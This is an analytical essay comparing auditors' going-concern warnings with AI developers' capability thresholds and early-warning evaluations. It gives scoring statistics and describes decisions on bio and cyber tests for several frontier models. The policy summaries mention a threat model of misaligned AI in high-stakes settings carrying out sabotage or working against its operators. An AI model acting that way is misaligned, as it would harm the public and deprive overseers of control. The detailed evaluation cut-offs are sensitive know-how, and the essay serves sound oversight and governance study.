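# Early warning triggers for dangerous AI capabilities, and what going-concern opinions show about alarms that change outcomes

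## What are going-concern opinions and capability thresholds?

A going-concern opinion is an auditor's published statement of substantial doubt that a company can stay in business for about the next year. A capability threshold is a predefined level of dangerous ability in an AI model at which the developer plans to strengthen its safeguards, hold back release or take some other step. Auditors have issued going-concern opinions for decades. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, published its first set of capability thresholds in September 2023, and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, followed that December.

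Going-concern opinions and capability thresholds both require someone with inside knowledge to decide whether to warn of an event that may never happen. A warning does harm whether or not the event happens. A bank that reads of an auditor's doubts about a company may refuse to renew its loan, and a developer that declares a threshold crossed may have to keep a finished model off the market while rivals sell theirs. Silence also does harm, but mostly to other people, such as the suppliers of a company that collapses without notice or the victims of an attack that an AI model made easier. Whoever decides usually has a stake in the answer, because companies pay their own auditors and AI developers mostly evaluate their own models.

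### From signs of distress to a paragraph in the audit report

Accountants normally prepare a company's accounts on the assumption that it will stay in business. This assumption affects many of the numbers on a balance sheet, because a factory is worth much more to a business that will run it for ten years than to a liquidator who must sell it by the end of the month. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the audits of companies listed in the United States, sets out the auditor's duties on this question in its standard *AS 2415*. Under the standard, the accounts assume that the company will survive "in the absence of significant information to the contrary". The contrary information is usually that the company cannot pay its debts as they fall due without selling important assets, renegotiating what it owes or doing something similarly drastic.

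The auditor finds signs of this during ordinary audit work and does not have to run special tests. The signs include repeated operating losses, a missed loan payment, suppliers who no longer give credit, the loss of a main customer, and a lawsuit big enough to put the company out of business. No single sign is decisive, so the auditor weighs them together.

If together they raise serious doubt, the auditor asks management what it plans to do. The usual remedies are to sell assets, borrow or restructure debt, cut or postpone spending, and raise money from shareholders. The auditor then judges how likely the plan is to work. Much of the difficulty is in this judgment, because a signed credit line and a hopeful conversation with an investor can look much alike in a cash forecast.

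If the auditor still has substantial doubt after weighing management's plans, the auditor adds an explanatory paragraph to the audit report. The paragraph must contain the words "substantial doubt" and "going concern", and the PCAOB does not let auditors soften the conclusion with conditional phrasing, such as saying there may be doubt if the refinancing falls through. The paragraph does not mean that the accounts are wrong, and the auditor will often give them a clean opinion in the same report. If the plans have dispelled the doubt, the auditor does not add the paragraph, though the notes to the accounts may still describe the trouble. A listed company publishes its annual report, so shareholders, lenders, suppliers, employees and competitors can all read the warning at the same time.

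The PCAOB does not set a numerical probability for "substantial doubt", so two auditors can agree that a company has a 30% chance of failing and disagree about whether to report substantial doubt.

Management has a parallel duty. According to the Center for Audit Quality, an industry body for US audit firms, the accounting rule ASU 2014-15 requires management to evaluate and disclose substantial doubt, and the auditor then assesses that evaluation and makes its own under AS 2415. The two evaluations cover different periods. Management looks one year ahead from the day it issues the accounts, while the auditor's period ends no later than one year after the date of the accounts themselves. If a company's financial year ends in December and it publishes its accounts in March, the auditor's period has only about nine months left at publication. A debt due the following February falls outside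 that period but inside management's. The PCAOB cited management's newer duties as part of the background to its project on whether to revise AS 2415.

Most other countries use or adapt the standards of the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB). Its term is "material uncertainty related to going concern", but the reasoning follows much the same order. The IAASB's revised standard, *ISA 570 (Revised 2024), Going Concern* (2025), takes effect for audits of financial periods that begin on or after 15 December 2026. For companies that report by calendar year, it will first apply to the 2027 accounts, which auditors will sign in early 2028. The IAASB (2025) presented the revision as a response to corporate failures that had raised questions about auditors' responsibilities. Management's assessment will have to cover at least twelve months from the approval of the accounts,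 rather than from the balance-sheet date as in the older version. Every audit report will also have to address going concern, even if only to state that the auditor found no material uncertainty.

Neither board asks auditors to predict bankruptcy. Under AS 2415, auditors are not responsible for predicting future events. If a company fails within a year of an audit report that contained no warning, the failure does not by itself show that the audit was bad. The absence of a warning should also not be read as assurance that the company will survive. The IAASB takes the same position.

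Researchers score the opinions as predictions anyway, by noting which companies in a set received a going-concern opinion and counting the bankruptcies over the next year. Auditors fairly object that one company's survival doesn't prove its auditor was mistaken. If a 40% chance of failure justifies a warning, six in ten companies at that level of risk will survive on average. The objection is weaker over thousands of companies, because opinions that did no better than chance at separating companies that fail from those that survive would be of little use to a lender, whatever their purpose under the standard.

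### From threat model to required response

AI developers set their thresholds in frontier safety policies, which are published rules for testing their most capable models and for what to do when those models become dangerous. The thresholds start from a threat model, a specific account of who might do what harm with a model's help and what stops them today. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, identifies expertise as the bottleneck for developing new kinds of biological and chemical weapons. Perhaps a few hundred people in the world can develop such a weapon from end to end. The worry is that a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programs could use a model instead of recruiting one of those specialists.

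Testers may then ask the model exam-style questions, have it attack a practice computer network, or check whether novices with the model get further with a laboratory task than novices without it. Each test is a proxy for the dangerous act, so someone has to argue from the result to what the model could do in a real case. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* uses automated tests, which are easy enough to run often, to get a rough signal. It uses slower studies, which may involve outside experts, to check what that signal means.

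An early-warning trigger is a test result set below the capability threshold, which prompts closer study or preparation before a model reaches that threshold. Developers use these triggers because models improve between tests and new safeguards can take months to build. OpenAI uses an "indicator threshold", a score on an automated test, chosen in advance, that suggests a model may have reached the real threshold. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, runs "early warning evaluations" and sets an alert threshold low enough that the alarm should go off in one round of tests before a model can reach the dangerous level by the next.

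It is hard to decide how far below a capability threshold to set the trigger, as Anthropic's experience shows. Its first policy called for a safety buffer equal to a sixfold increase in effective compute, a measure that combines computing power with the efficiency of the training methods. The company dropped the figure in October 2024 because the science of evaluation was too immature to predict the right margin confidently. The current policy has no fixed triggers of this kind, and Anthropic writes that it cannot give "highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will decide whether a model has passed a threshold.

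The threshold comes next, followed by the response the policy attaches to it. The three leading developers differ a good deal on both.

### The three policies in late 2026

OpenAI has the simplest structure, with two capability levels in each of the three areas it tracks: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattack, and AI self-improvement. High capability, in OpenAI's short definition, "could amplify existing pathways to severe harm", and Critical capability could open unprecedented new ones. Severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI commits not to deploy a model with High capability until safeguards have sufficiently minimized the risk. A Critical model also requires such safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, makes recommendations,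 and the company's leadership decides.

The wording of one level shows how much judgment this involves. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model is Critical for cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws of every severity level and build working attacks on them "in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention". It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal. Someone has to judge how many systems count as "many" and how well protected a system must be to count as "hardened". A 2025 forum commentary, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, described the level as sounding "extremely high". OpenAI placed its Astra model at this level in September 2026, as it announced in *Path to Astra*.

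OpenAI's Preparedness Framework dates from April 2025 and may soon change. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published in August, OpenAI wrote that it needed a broader approach and would evolve the framework. It has also published a Frontier Governance Framework for its legal duties in California and the European Union, but OpenAI (2026) still describes the Preparedness Framework as the foundation.

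Anthropic's policy, in the version effective from 8 July 2026, has four thresholds:

- **Known chemical and biological weapons.** The model can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such weapons and use them.
- **New chemical and biological weapons.** The model can stand in for the scarce experts described above.
- **Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings.** People rely heavily on AI systems that have wide access and enough autonomy that they could plausibly carry out sabotage, with a later catastrophe much likelier as a result.
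- **Automated research and development.** AI can fully automate, or dramatically accelerate, the work of large, top-tier research teams.

Anthropic's staff shorten the names of the two weapons thresholds to CB-1 and CB-2. Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.1 had CB-1 capabilities but fell short of CB-2.

The research threshold is the only one of the four that involves arithmetic. A developer meets it if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. A developer also meets it by observing or expecting AI progress at double the normal rate, if automation is plausibly a large part of the reason and the trend points to further acceleration. Doubling means making two years of baseline progress in one year. For example, if developers normally use 3 times as much computing power each year and make their algorithms 3 times as efficient,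 the normal gain is 9-fold and the doubled rate is 9 × 9 = 81-fold in a year. Doubling each researcher's productivity would not necessarily be enough, because twice the input rarely gives twice the progress. Anthropic admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize", and in November 2026 it determined that it had met the threshold based on what it expects from future models, as Zinner reported in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026).

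Anthropic's response to a model crossing a threshold is less definite than OpenAI's. For each threshold, Anthropic lists its own plans and a more demanding set of recommendations for the whole industry, which it "cannot commit to following" on its own. It promises to delay development or deployment as needed if it has a clear lead with a model past the research threshold, or if every competitor at that level has strong safety measures that Anthropic has yet to match. Otherwise, it mainly produces a Risk Report every three to six months, covering the dangers of its models, the safeguards in place and the remaining risk. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision.

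Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. These are the points at which a model without mitigations may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. They cover misuse, AI research and the possibility that a model works against its operators. Describing the September 2025 version of its framework, Google DeepMind (2025) wrote that it applies some mitigations before a model reaches a level. It also wrote that a full assessment goes beyond the early-warning tests and includes an explicit decision on whether the risk is acceptable. Version 3.1, from April 2026, added Tracked Capability Levels in certain domains.

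### Counting right and wrong warnings

If a warning and an event are each recorded as yes or no, there are four possible outcomes. The numbers below are invented and cover 1,000 companies in one year.

| | Company fails | Company survives |
|---|---|---|
| **Auditor warns** | 12 correct warnings | 48 false alarms |
| **Auditor does not warn** | 8 missed warnings | 932 correct silences |

Twenty of the 1,000 companies fail, so the base rate is 2%. The hit rate is the share of failures that came after a warning, 12 out of 20, or 60%. Precision is the share of warnings that were followed by a failure, 12 out of 60, or 20%. A regulator can use the hit rate to see how many failures came without warning, while a lender can use precision to judge how likely a company with a going-concern opinion is to fail.

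False alarms need some care, because the same 48 companies make up 80% of the warnings and only about 5% of the survivors. Both figures can go by the name of a false-alarm rate. (Most audit researchers call a false alarm a Type I error and a missed warning a Type II error, but some papers swap the labels.)

The base rate has a large effect on precision, even if the skill of the person giving the warning stays the same. Write *h* for the hit rate, *f* for the share of survivors who receive a warning, and *b* for the base rate. Then

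precision = *hb* / (*hb* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

With *h* at 60%, *f* at 4.9% and *b* at 2%, precision is the 20% given above. If failures were ten times rarer, at 0.2%, precision would fall to about 2.4%, and about 40 of every 41 warnings would be false alarms. Anyone who watches for rare disasters has to accept either a high share of false alarms or a lower hit rate.

All of this assumes that the warning doesn't affect whether the company fails, but it may. Suppose a bank reads a going-concern opinion and calls in its loan, which bankrupts a company that would otherwise have survived. The company moves from the "survives" column to the "fails" column, and the auditor's precision goes up. Researchers call the added chance of bankruptcy caused by the opinion itself the inducement effect, and a warning that helps cause the event it predicts is a self-fulfilling alarm. If the opinion instead alarms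 the owners into putting in new money and they save the business, it is a self-defeating alarm, and it goes into the table as a mistake even though it helped prevent the failure.

For AI, it is also not obvious which event to count. The capability is a better choice than the harm, such as an attack with a weapon that the model helped to design. Developers add safeguards at a threshold to prevent the harm, so if harm were the event, every success would count as a false alarm. If the event is the capability, a false alarm is a declaration that a model can do something it cannot do, and a missed warning is a dangerous ability that the developer failed to declare. The capability is still hard to measure, because nobody can run the full experiment.

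### Where the comparison fits and where it strains

A developer's safeguards are the closest match to management's rescue plan, but they are assessed at a different stage. An auditor weighs the plan before deciding whether to warn, so a going-concern opinion describes the risk that remains after accounting for the plan. A capability threshold describes what the model could do without safeguards, and their adequacy is assessed afterwards. Anthropic's Risk Reports estimate remaining risk, so in this respect they resemble a going-concern opinion more than its thresholds do.

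A developer can also require evidence that a model is below a threshold, whereas an auditor presumes that a company will survive unless the evidence indicates otherwise. In August 2026, OpenAI tightened its controls on Astra because it could not rule out that the model was Critical, some weeks before concluding that it was. This default is more cautious, but it gets harder to apply selectively as models improve. Anthropic (2026) wrote in February that confidently ruling out one of the research thresholds in its policy at the time was becoming increasingly difficult and took more subjective judgment than it would like. If a developer can rule out very little, a rule of this kind will trigger an alarm for nearly every new model.

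| | Going-concern opinion | Capability threshold |
|---|---|---|
| **Who warns** | An outside auditor, whom the company pays | The developer itself, sometimes with outside testers or reviewers |
| **About what** | Substantial doubt that the company can stay in business, after allowing for management's plans | A dangerous ability of the model, before allowing for safeguards |
| **Over what period** | In the US, up to one year from the date of the accounts; under the revised ISA 570, at least twelve months from their approval | No fixed period: usually what the model can do now, though Anthropic's research threshold also counts expected progress |
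| **On what evidence** | Accounts, cash forecasts, loan terms and management's plans | Proxy tests, expert judgment and, for AI research, the pace of progress |
| **With what consequence** | A paragraph in a public report; lenders, investors and suppliers decide what to do about it | Stronger safeguards or delayed release under the developer's own policy; public disclosure varies |

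## How often are going-concern warnings wrong?

Most companies that receive a going-concern opinion do not go bankrupt within a year. In the two large US datasets described below, auditors had issued warnings before only a little over half of the bankruptcies. These error rates depend a good deal on how researchers count. For example, tracking the same set of opinions for longer can raise the share that appear correct tenfold.

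### Two US datasets

*Audit Reporting for Going-Concern Uncertainty* (Carson and colleagues, 2013) covered 88,359 company-years from 2000 to 2010, counting each company once for every year it was in the data. Auditors issued 14,055 going-concern opinions, and 396 companies went bankrupt. Auditors had warned about 238 of those bankruptcies (60.1%). They also warned about 15.7% of the survivors, and because survivors far outnumbered bankruptcies, this came to about 13,800 warnings. As a result, 98.3% of the companies with a going-concern opinion did not file for bankruptcy within a year.

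The second dataset, from *Do Forecasts of Bankruptcy Cause Bankruptcy?* (Papakostas, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), covers 20,773 company-years from 2000 to 2014. It includes 1,535 going-concern opinions and 522 bankruptcies within a year of the audit report, with 282 cases of both. These counts give a hit rate of 54%, the share of bankruptcies that auditors had warned about, and a precision of 18%, the share of warnings followed by bankruptcy. Auditors also issued warnings in 1,253 of the 20,251 company-years without a bankruptcy, or 6%.

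| | Carson and colleagues, 2000–2010 | Papakostas and colleagues, 2000–2014 |
|---|---|---|
| **Company-years** | 88,359 | 20,773 |
| **Base rate of bankruptcy** | 0.45% | 2.5% |
| **Hit rate** | 60% | 54% |
| **Share of survivors warned** | 15.7% | 6.2% |
| **Precision** | 1.7% | 18% |
| **Bankruptcy rate without a warning** | 0.21% | 1.2% |

The hit rates are close, but precision differs by a factor of about eleven. It is easiest to see why by using odds, meaning the number of bankruptcies for each survivor. With *h* for the hit rate and *f* for the share of survivors warned,

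odds of bankruptcy after a warning = (*h* / *f*) × odds of bankruptcy among all companies.

For Carson and colleagues this is 3.8 × 0.0045, or about 0.017. For Papakostas and colleagues it is 8.7 × 0.026, or about 0.225, 13 times higher. Most of the gap comes from the higher base rate, which accounts for a factor of 5.7, while the auditors' better separation of failures from survivors accounts for a factor of 2.3. If the auditors in the second dataset had kept the same hit rate and false-alarm rate but worked at the first dataset's base rate, their precision would have been just under 4%.

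The base rates differ partly because the datasets include different companies. Papakostas and colleagues merged three databases and used stock prices, daily returns and short interest (a measure of bets against a share) for each company. Requiring these data tends to exclude the smallest companies, whose shares barely trade and which receive many warnings. This can't be the whole explanation, because the smaller dataset has more bankruptcies than the larger one. It runs four years longer, and the two teams probably also identified or matched bankruptcies differently. I would therefore be wary of quoting either 1.7% or 18% as the precision of American auditors in general.

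A warning can be useful even if its precision is low. In Carson and colleagues' data, a company with a going-concern opinion was about eight times as likely to go bankrupt as a company without one, and in the smaller dataset about fifteen times. Accuracy is a poor guide here. The auditors in the larger dataset were right about 84% of the time, while someone who never warned would have been right 99.6% of the time without flagging a single bankruptcy. The auditors warned about 1 in 6 survivors, but to reach 50% precision at that base rate without losing any hits, they could have warned only about 1 in 370.

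### How long to wait, and for what

All of these figures track companies for only a year. Nogler (1995) followed 157 companies with going-concern opinions until their situations were resolved, and found that 33% went bankrupt and 35% stayed viable. About a third did neither. A company can also merge or close down without filing for bankruptcy, and it isn't obvious whether a warning was wrong in such cases. The longer follow-up explains only part of the gap between 33% and 1.7%, because Nogler's sample is small and old, and it counts companies rather than company-years.

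Dutch data allow a cleaner comparison, because Bosman, in *Accountability under pressure*, checked the same opinions against bankruptcies over two periods. Dutch auditors reported 2,716 going-concern opinions for the financial years 2012 to 2018. Bosman found that 20 of the companies went bankrupt within 12 months of the balance-sheet date, a precision of 0.7%, and 213 had done so within 36 months, or 7.8%.

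Much of that first year had passed before anyone outside the company could read the warning. Bankrupt companies that filed accounts published them an average of 295 days after the balance-sheet date, which left about ten weeks of the twelve months. Readers of the accounts would care more about what happens after publication, so the 0.7% figure makes the opinions look worse than they were in practice.

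Repeated warnings also lower one-year precision. Audit Analytics' *Going Concerns* (2021), a review of twenty years of US filings, estimates that auditors issued 1,782 going-concern opinions for the 2019 financial year. About 1,267 went to companies that had also received one the year before, and the other 515 were new. If those numbers held steady, a company would spend an average of about three and a half years under warning (1,782 divided by 515). Even if every company eventually went bankrupt, only about 29% of the opinions would come in the final year before bankruptcy, and a one-year test would count the other 71% as false alarms.

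A yes-or-no outcome poorly describes what happened to the 1,785 companies that received going-concern opinions for 2018. By November 2020, 1,224 of them had received another going-concern opinion for 2019, 148 had received a clean one, and 413 had filed no audit opinion. Some of the 413 were only late, but Audit Analytics counted 310 as having gone private, gone out of business or stopped reporting. That is 17% of the companies warned, roughly ten times the one-year bankruptcy rate that Carson and colleagues found in earlier years. Going private is not a failure, so 17% overstates the failure rate, but counting only bankruptcy filings probably understates it.

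Rescued companies also count as false alarms, and Bosman points out that a company may restructure or refinance instead of going bankrupt. The warning and the scoring rule refer to different events. Anyone who plans to judge a set of triggers by their record would do well to decide first which event counts and how long to wait for it.

### Bankruptcies that no warning preceded

The error rate for missed warnings also depends on the denominator. Bosman identified 572 bankruptcies between 2012 and 2020 among Dutch organizations subject to mandatory audit. Only 62 of them had filed an audit opinion for the year before bankruptcy, and 39 of those opinions contained no going-concern warning, a miss rate of 63%. Dividing the same 39 cases by the 137,838 audits known to have ended without a warning gives an error rate of 0.03%. The first rate measures how often a bankrupt company's filed opinion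 had lacked a warning, and the second measures how often an opinion without a warning was followed by bankruptcy.

Neither figure covers the 510 organizations that filed no audit opinion for their last year. Of all 572 bankruptcies, 23 (4%) came after a public warning from the auditor in that year. Some auditors had seen the trouble. For example, the bankruptcy trustee of the clothing company Mexx reported that Deloitte, its auditor, had warned management privately in June 2014, more than eight months before the bankruptcy. The company then filed unaudited accounts that September, so suppliers reading the trade register could not have known about the warning.

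British figures are also poor. The Audit Reform Lab, a research group at the University of Sheffield, examined the 250 largest listed companies that collapsed between 2010 and 2022, and found that three in four had received no going-concern warning in the year before. Among the four biggest audit firms, the share of collapsed companies that had received a warning ranged from 20% at EY to 38% at KPMG. For the other firms it was 17%. The ICAEW, the professional body for chartered accountants in England and Wales, objected that the researchers had said too little about company directors and about the government's decision to withdraw planned reforms. These objections concern who is to blame and don't affect the count. A more serious limitation is that the group looked only at companies that collapsed, so auditors could have scored perfectly by warning every company.

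The British hit rate of about 25% is less than half the American figures, and company size may be one reason. Carson and colleagues found that 36.7% of the smallest US companies received going-concern opinions, against 0.33% of the largest. Small companies fail more often, and they have fewer assets to sell and fewer banks to turn to. If auditors warn whenever the chance of failure passes a fixed level, they will warn few large companies, and the large companies that fail will more often do so without a warning. Auditors may also be more lenient with large clients, but the gap between small and large companies doesn't prove it.

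A missed warning also matters more when the company is large, so a hit rate that counts every failure equally can look acceptable even when the warnings miss most of the damage. Bosman lists the 25 biggest Dutch bankruptcies, which account for €11.4 billion of the €15.7 billion in creditors' claims across the whole sample. Auditors had put a going-concern warning on the last accounts of 8 of the 25 (32%), but those eight account for only about 19% of the €11.4 billion, because none of the three largest failures had a warning.

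The pandemic raised the share of Dutch audits with going-concern opinions from 3.09% in 2019 (504 opinions) to 10.58% in 2020 (1,759 opinions). Over the same period, Dutch bankruptcies of all kinds fell from 3,209 to 2,703. Precision must have dropped sharply unless many of the companies that received warnings failed later. Bosman's three-year follow-up can't show whether they did, because it ends with the opinions for 2018. In the United States, going-concern opinions had fallen from a peak of 3,358 for 2008 to the estimated 1,782 for 2019, though that was still 15.2% of all audit opinions. Audit Analytics attributed the small drop in the final year to companies leaving the data rather than to better business.

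### Auditors compared with statistical models

Auditors do badly only if someone else could do better with the same companies. The usual comparison is with a statistical model that uses figures such as debt, profit and cash to estimate each company's probability of default, which is broader than bankruptcy because it includes missed payments. The model is more flexible because its user can set the warning threshold at any probability, while an auditor can only include a going-concern paragraph or leave it out.

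In *Do going concern opinions provide incremental information to predict corporate defaults?*, Gutiérrez, Krupa and colleagues (2020) compared going-concern opinions with statistical models, using data from 1996 to 2015. The opinions alone predicted defaults about as well as a model that used financial ratios. Since the opinions and the model did not pick out exactly the same companies, the researchers also tested how much adding the opinions improved several models. In a model with both ratios and stock-market data, the opinions raised the number of correctly predicted defaults by 4.4%, so a model that had caught 100 defaults would now catch about 104. They did not increase what the paper calls Type II errors, which are presumably false alarms, since catching more defaults can only reduce the number missed.

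The gain over share prices is modest, but those prices already combine the judgments of many investors with money at stake. One likely source of the gain is what auditors see inside the company. Papakostas and colleagues mention confidential documents and firsthand knowledge of matters such as corporate culture, neither of which appears in a database. Research on other countries, and on US models that include stock analysts' forecasts, also finds that going-concern opinions add information.

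How much going-concern opinions add to bankruptcy predictions may depend on how much work auditors do. *Are Auditors' Going-Concern Evaluations More Useful after SOX?* (Foster and Ward, 2012) studied distressed US companies before and after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which required more extensive audit procedures. Audit opinions improved bankruptcy models more after the act than before it. Other things also changed in those years, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the extra procedures.

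On this evidence, auditors who ignore the models and lenders who use only a model are both giving up information. A model can also be updated every day with new share prices, while an auditor normally reports once a year.

### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank's parent company filed its annual report, SVB Financial Group's *Form 10-K* (2023), on 24 February 2023. The report listed assets of $211.8 billion and deposits of $173.1 billion at the end of 2022. KPMG gave the accounts a clean opinion with no going-concern warning, and the bank failed on 10 March, 14 days after the filing.

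The fullest account of the audit is *This Industry Is a Joke* (2025), which the Democratic minority staff of the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations wrote after reviewing more than 400,000 pages of documents. The day before it finished the audit, KPMG completed a going-concern analysis that included a checklist of circumstances that might threaten the bank's survival. KPMG identified no such circumstances, but the Senate staff counted at least six that the firm knew about. If the staff are right, the process failed at its first step, before any question of management's plans came up.

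Some of the trouble was visible at the time. The bank's deposits had fallen by $25 billion, or 13%, in the last nine months of 2022, as The Wall Street Journal (2023) reported a few days after the collapse. Rising interest rates had also cut the value of the long-term assets the bank held against those deposits. The speed of the collapse was much harder to foresee. After the bank announced on 8 March that it needed emergency capital, depositors tried to withdraw more than $140 billion within 48 hours, about four-fifths of its year-end deposits.

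KPMG stands by its audits. It told the Journal that it isn't responsible for what happens after an audit is complete, and it later told the Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations that bank regulators had also judged the bank unlikely to fail. Dan Goelzer, a former member of the PCAOB, told Bloomberg Government in *KPMG's Work for Silicon Valley Bank Exposes Audit Limits* that a clean opinion does not necessarily mean a company is "stable and fine". The Senate staff took no position on whether KPMG had broken auditing standards. The case counts as a missed warning, but that doesn't show whether a careful auditor should have warned. Warning about a bank is also awkward because a public statement of doubt could itself start a run.

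KPMG audited two other banks that collapsed that spring. Signature Bank failed 11 days after its clean opinion, and First Republic failed 62 days after its own. Senators Blumenthal and Johnson (2023) pointed out in a letter to KPMG that these two and Silicon Valley Bank were three of the four largest bank failures in US history. KPMG kept evaluating First Republic after the other two had failed. According to the Senate staff, the auditor had concerns about First Republic's ability to survive but did not raise them with the board, even when the bank published its quarterly earnings seven days before it collapsed.

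## How well do capability thresholds detect dangerous capabilities?

Nobody knows the hit rate or the precision of capability thresholds. Researchers could score auditors because hundreds of companies went bankrupt, but there is no comparable list of AI models known to be dangerous. The record so far is a few decisions from 2025 and 2026. In most of the early ones, the developer said only that its tests could not rule the capability out.

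### Claude Opus 4

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under safeguards it called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). Its policy at the time required these safeguards for a model that could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The safeguards include filters that block a narrow class of weapons-related answers, and tighter security against theft of the model. Anthropic concentrated its own tests on biology.

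| Test | Cut-off | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|
| **Planning trial with human participants** | Up to 2.8 times the control group's score: acceptable risk. 5 times or more: significant added risk | 2.53 times |
| **Long virology task 1** | Below 50% rules the danger out, above 80% rules it in | 83% |
| **Long virology task 2** | Same | 72% |
| **Virology questions with images** | Experts' average, 22.1% | Above it, as was the previous model |
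| **Weapons knowledge questions** | As good as experts on 27 of 33 | 17 of 33 |
| **Evading the screening of DNA orders** | One workable design that gets past several screens | None |
| **Laboratory-work benchmark** | Human level on all four parts | Three of four |

The planning trial most closely resembled the real danger. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some had only basic internet resources, while others also had a version of Claude without its safeguards. Graders at Deloitte gave the internet-only group an average score of 25% and the group with Claude Opus 4 an average of 63%. Every participant made at least one critical error.

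By the cut-off, 2.53 was an acceptable result. Anthropic nevertheless called it "sufficiently close that we are unable to rule out ASL-3". The caution is easy to defend, because the measurement was so rough. Both averages came with a margin of 13 points either way. At the extremes of those margins, the ratio could be as low as 1.3 or as high as 6.3, which takes in both cut-offs. The upper cut-off also had a problem of its own. With the control group at 25%, a perfect score would have been only four times as high, so no model could have reached five. (Anthropic gave an alternative, a "raw uplift" of 0.8, but that was equally out of reach if it meant a gain of 80 percentage points.)

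Of the other tests, only the first virology task crossed a cut-off that was still informative, so Anthropic based its decision on a judgment about the whole set. Its announcement said that it had "not yet determined" whether Opus 4 needed the protections, and that it might remove them if later testing cleared the model. The company described the step as "a precautionary and provisional action" (quoted in Ho and Berg, 2025, *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*). Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model released at the same time, scored 1.70 times the control group and fell between the two cut-offs on both virology tasks. Anthropic judged it to be below the threshold.

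### OpenAI's first two "High" classifications

OpenAI made its first High classification in biology two months later, for ChatGPT agent, a model that can browse the web and run code. High means that a model could meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm. OpenAI wrote in its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) that it did not have "definitive evidence" that the model could do this and was taking a precautionary approach.

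ChatGPT agent's scores were close to those of o3, an earlier model that OpenAI had not classified as High. On questions about faulty laboratory procedures, it beat every earlier model but scored below the median expert (42%). On practical knowledge that scientists rarely write down, it beat the 80th-percentile expert (63%) but fell short of the experts' consensus answers (80%), as did every other model tested. The clearest gain was on ten very hard biology questions that depend on searching the literature. ChatGPT agent answered four, and o3 averaged 1.5. Seven outside experts tried the model and saw substantial potential to help users, but found wrong details that could set back a semi-experienced attacker by months.

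OpenAI said that its models had already been "on the cusp" of High, and that small gains could together carry a model across the threshold even if none looked important alone. This is a reasonable way to treat a slow trend, but it means no particular test result set off the alarm. OpenAI used almost the same wording for GPT-5 in August.

The first High classification in cybersecurity followed in February 2026, for the programming model GPT-5.3-Codex. In this area, a High model removes a bottleneck to large-scale cyberattacks, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes three tests, each with a "canary threshold", a score below which OpenAI would rule High out:

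- **Professional hacking puzzles.** The model matched its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex.
- **CVE-Bench, a set of real flaws in web applications.** It succeeded in 90% of attempts, up from 87%.
- **Cyber Range, a set of simulated networks.** It completed 12 of 15 attack scenarios, up from 8.

GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three canary thresholds. OpenAI's written account does not give the threshold values. OpenAI considers passing all three necessary but not sufficient for High capability, so it again wrote that it could not rule High out. It had not classified GPT-5.2-Codex as High because the model lacked consistency, which CVE-Bench is supposed to measure. If CVE-Bench was the deciding test, the margin was about three attempts out of 102.

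Irregular, an outside security laboratory, found that GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded in 86% of its network-attack attempts, 72% of its attempts to find and exploit flaws, and 53% of its attempts to evade detection. The older GPT-5.2 Thinking scored 100%, 80% and 53%. GPT-5.3-Codex solved none of the challenges in a harder set of multi-stage attacks. Irregular ran the models with different software, so their scores aren't directly comparable. Still, if GPT-5.3-Codex deserved the classification, OpenAI may have missed a warning on GPT-5.2 Thinking.

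The announcement did not convey the doubt about whether the model had reached the High threshold. Fortune (2026) quoted OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as writing that this was "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity". OpenAI then applied High cybersecurity safeguards to a general-purpose model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, and later to GPT-5.5 Instant.

### Google's early-warning alerts

Google's alerts are closer to an auditor's warning, because they are about whether a model may reach a Critical Capability Level before the next round of tests. According to the technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro set off the first cybersecurity alert by solving 6 of 12 challenges set at the level of an experienced professional. A challenge counted as solved if at least one of 30 to 50 attempts succeeded. Google responded by testing more often and speeding up its work on safeguards.

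In August 2025, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a version that spends longer on each problem, set off an alert for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) lists the result as "More evaluation needed", and Google added safeguards while it kept studying the model. The cybersecurity alert also stayed in force, although Deep Think solved only 4 of the 12 hard challenges, fewer than Gemini 2.5 Pro.

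By November, Gemini 3 Pro could solve 11 of the 12. Google had expected this test to become too easy and had commissioned 13 challenges that were more realistic, each a complete attack with several stages. Gemini 3 Pro solved none of them from start to finish. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) concluded that the model had set off the alert without reaching the critical level. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the same result, according to the extract of its model card on ConductAtlas.

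These alerts can be scored, at least crudely. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Deep Think and Gemini 3 Pro each set off the cybersecurity alert, and each time the next model in the series was below the critical level. Researchers who apply a yes-or-no standard to auditors would count these as three false alarms in a row. That standard is harsh, since Google claimed only that the level *might* be reached, and the jump from 6 to 11 hard challenges suggests that the first alert reflected a real trend. The standard is similarly harsh on repeated going-concern opinions.

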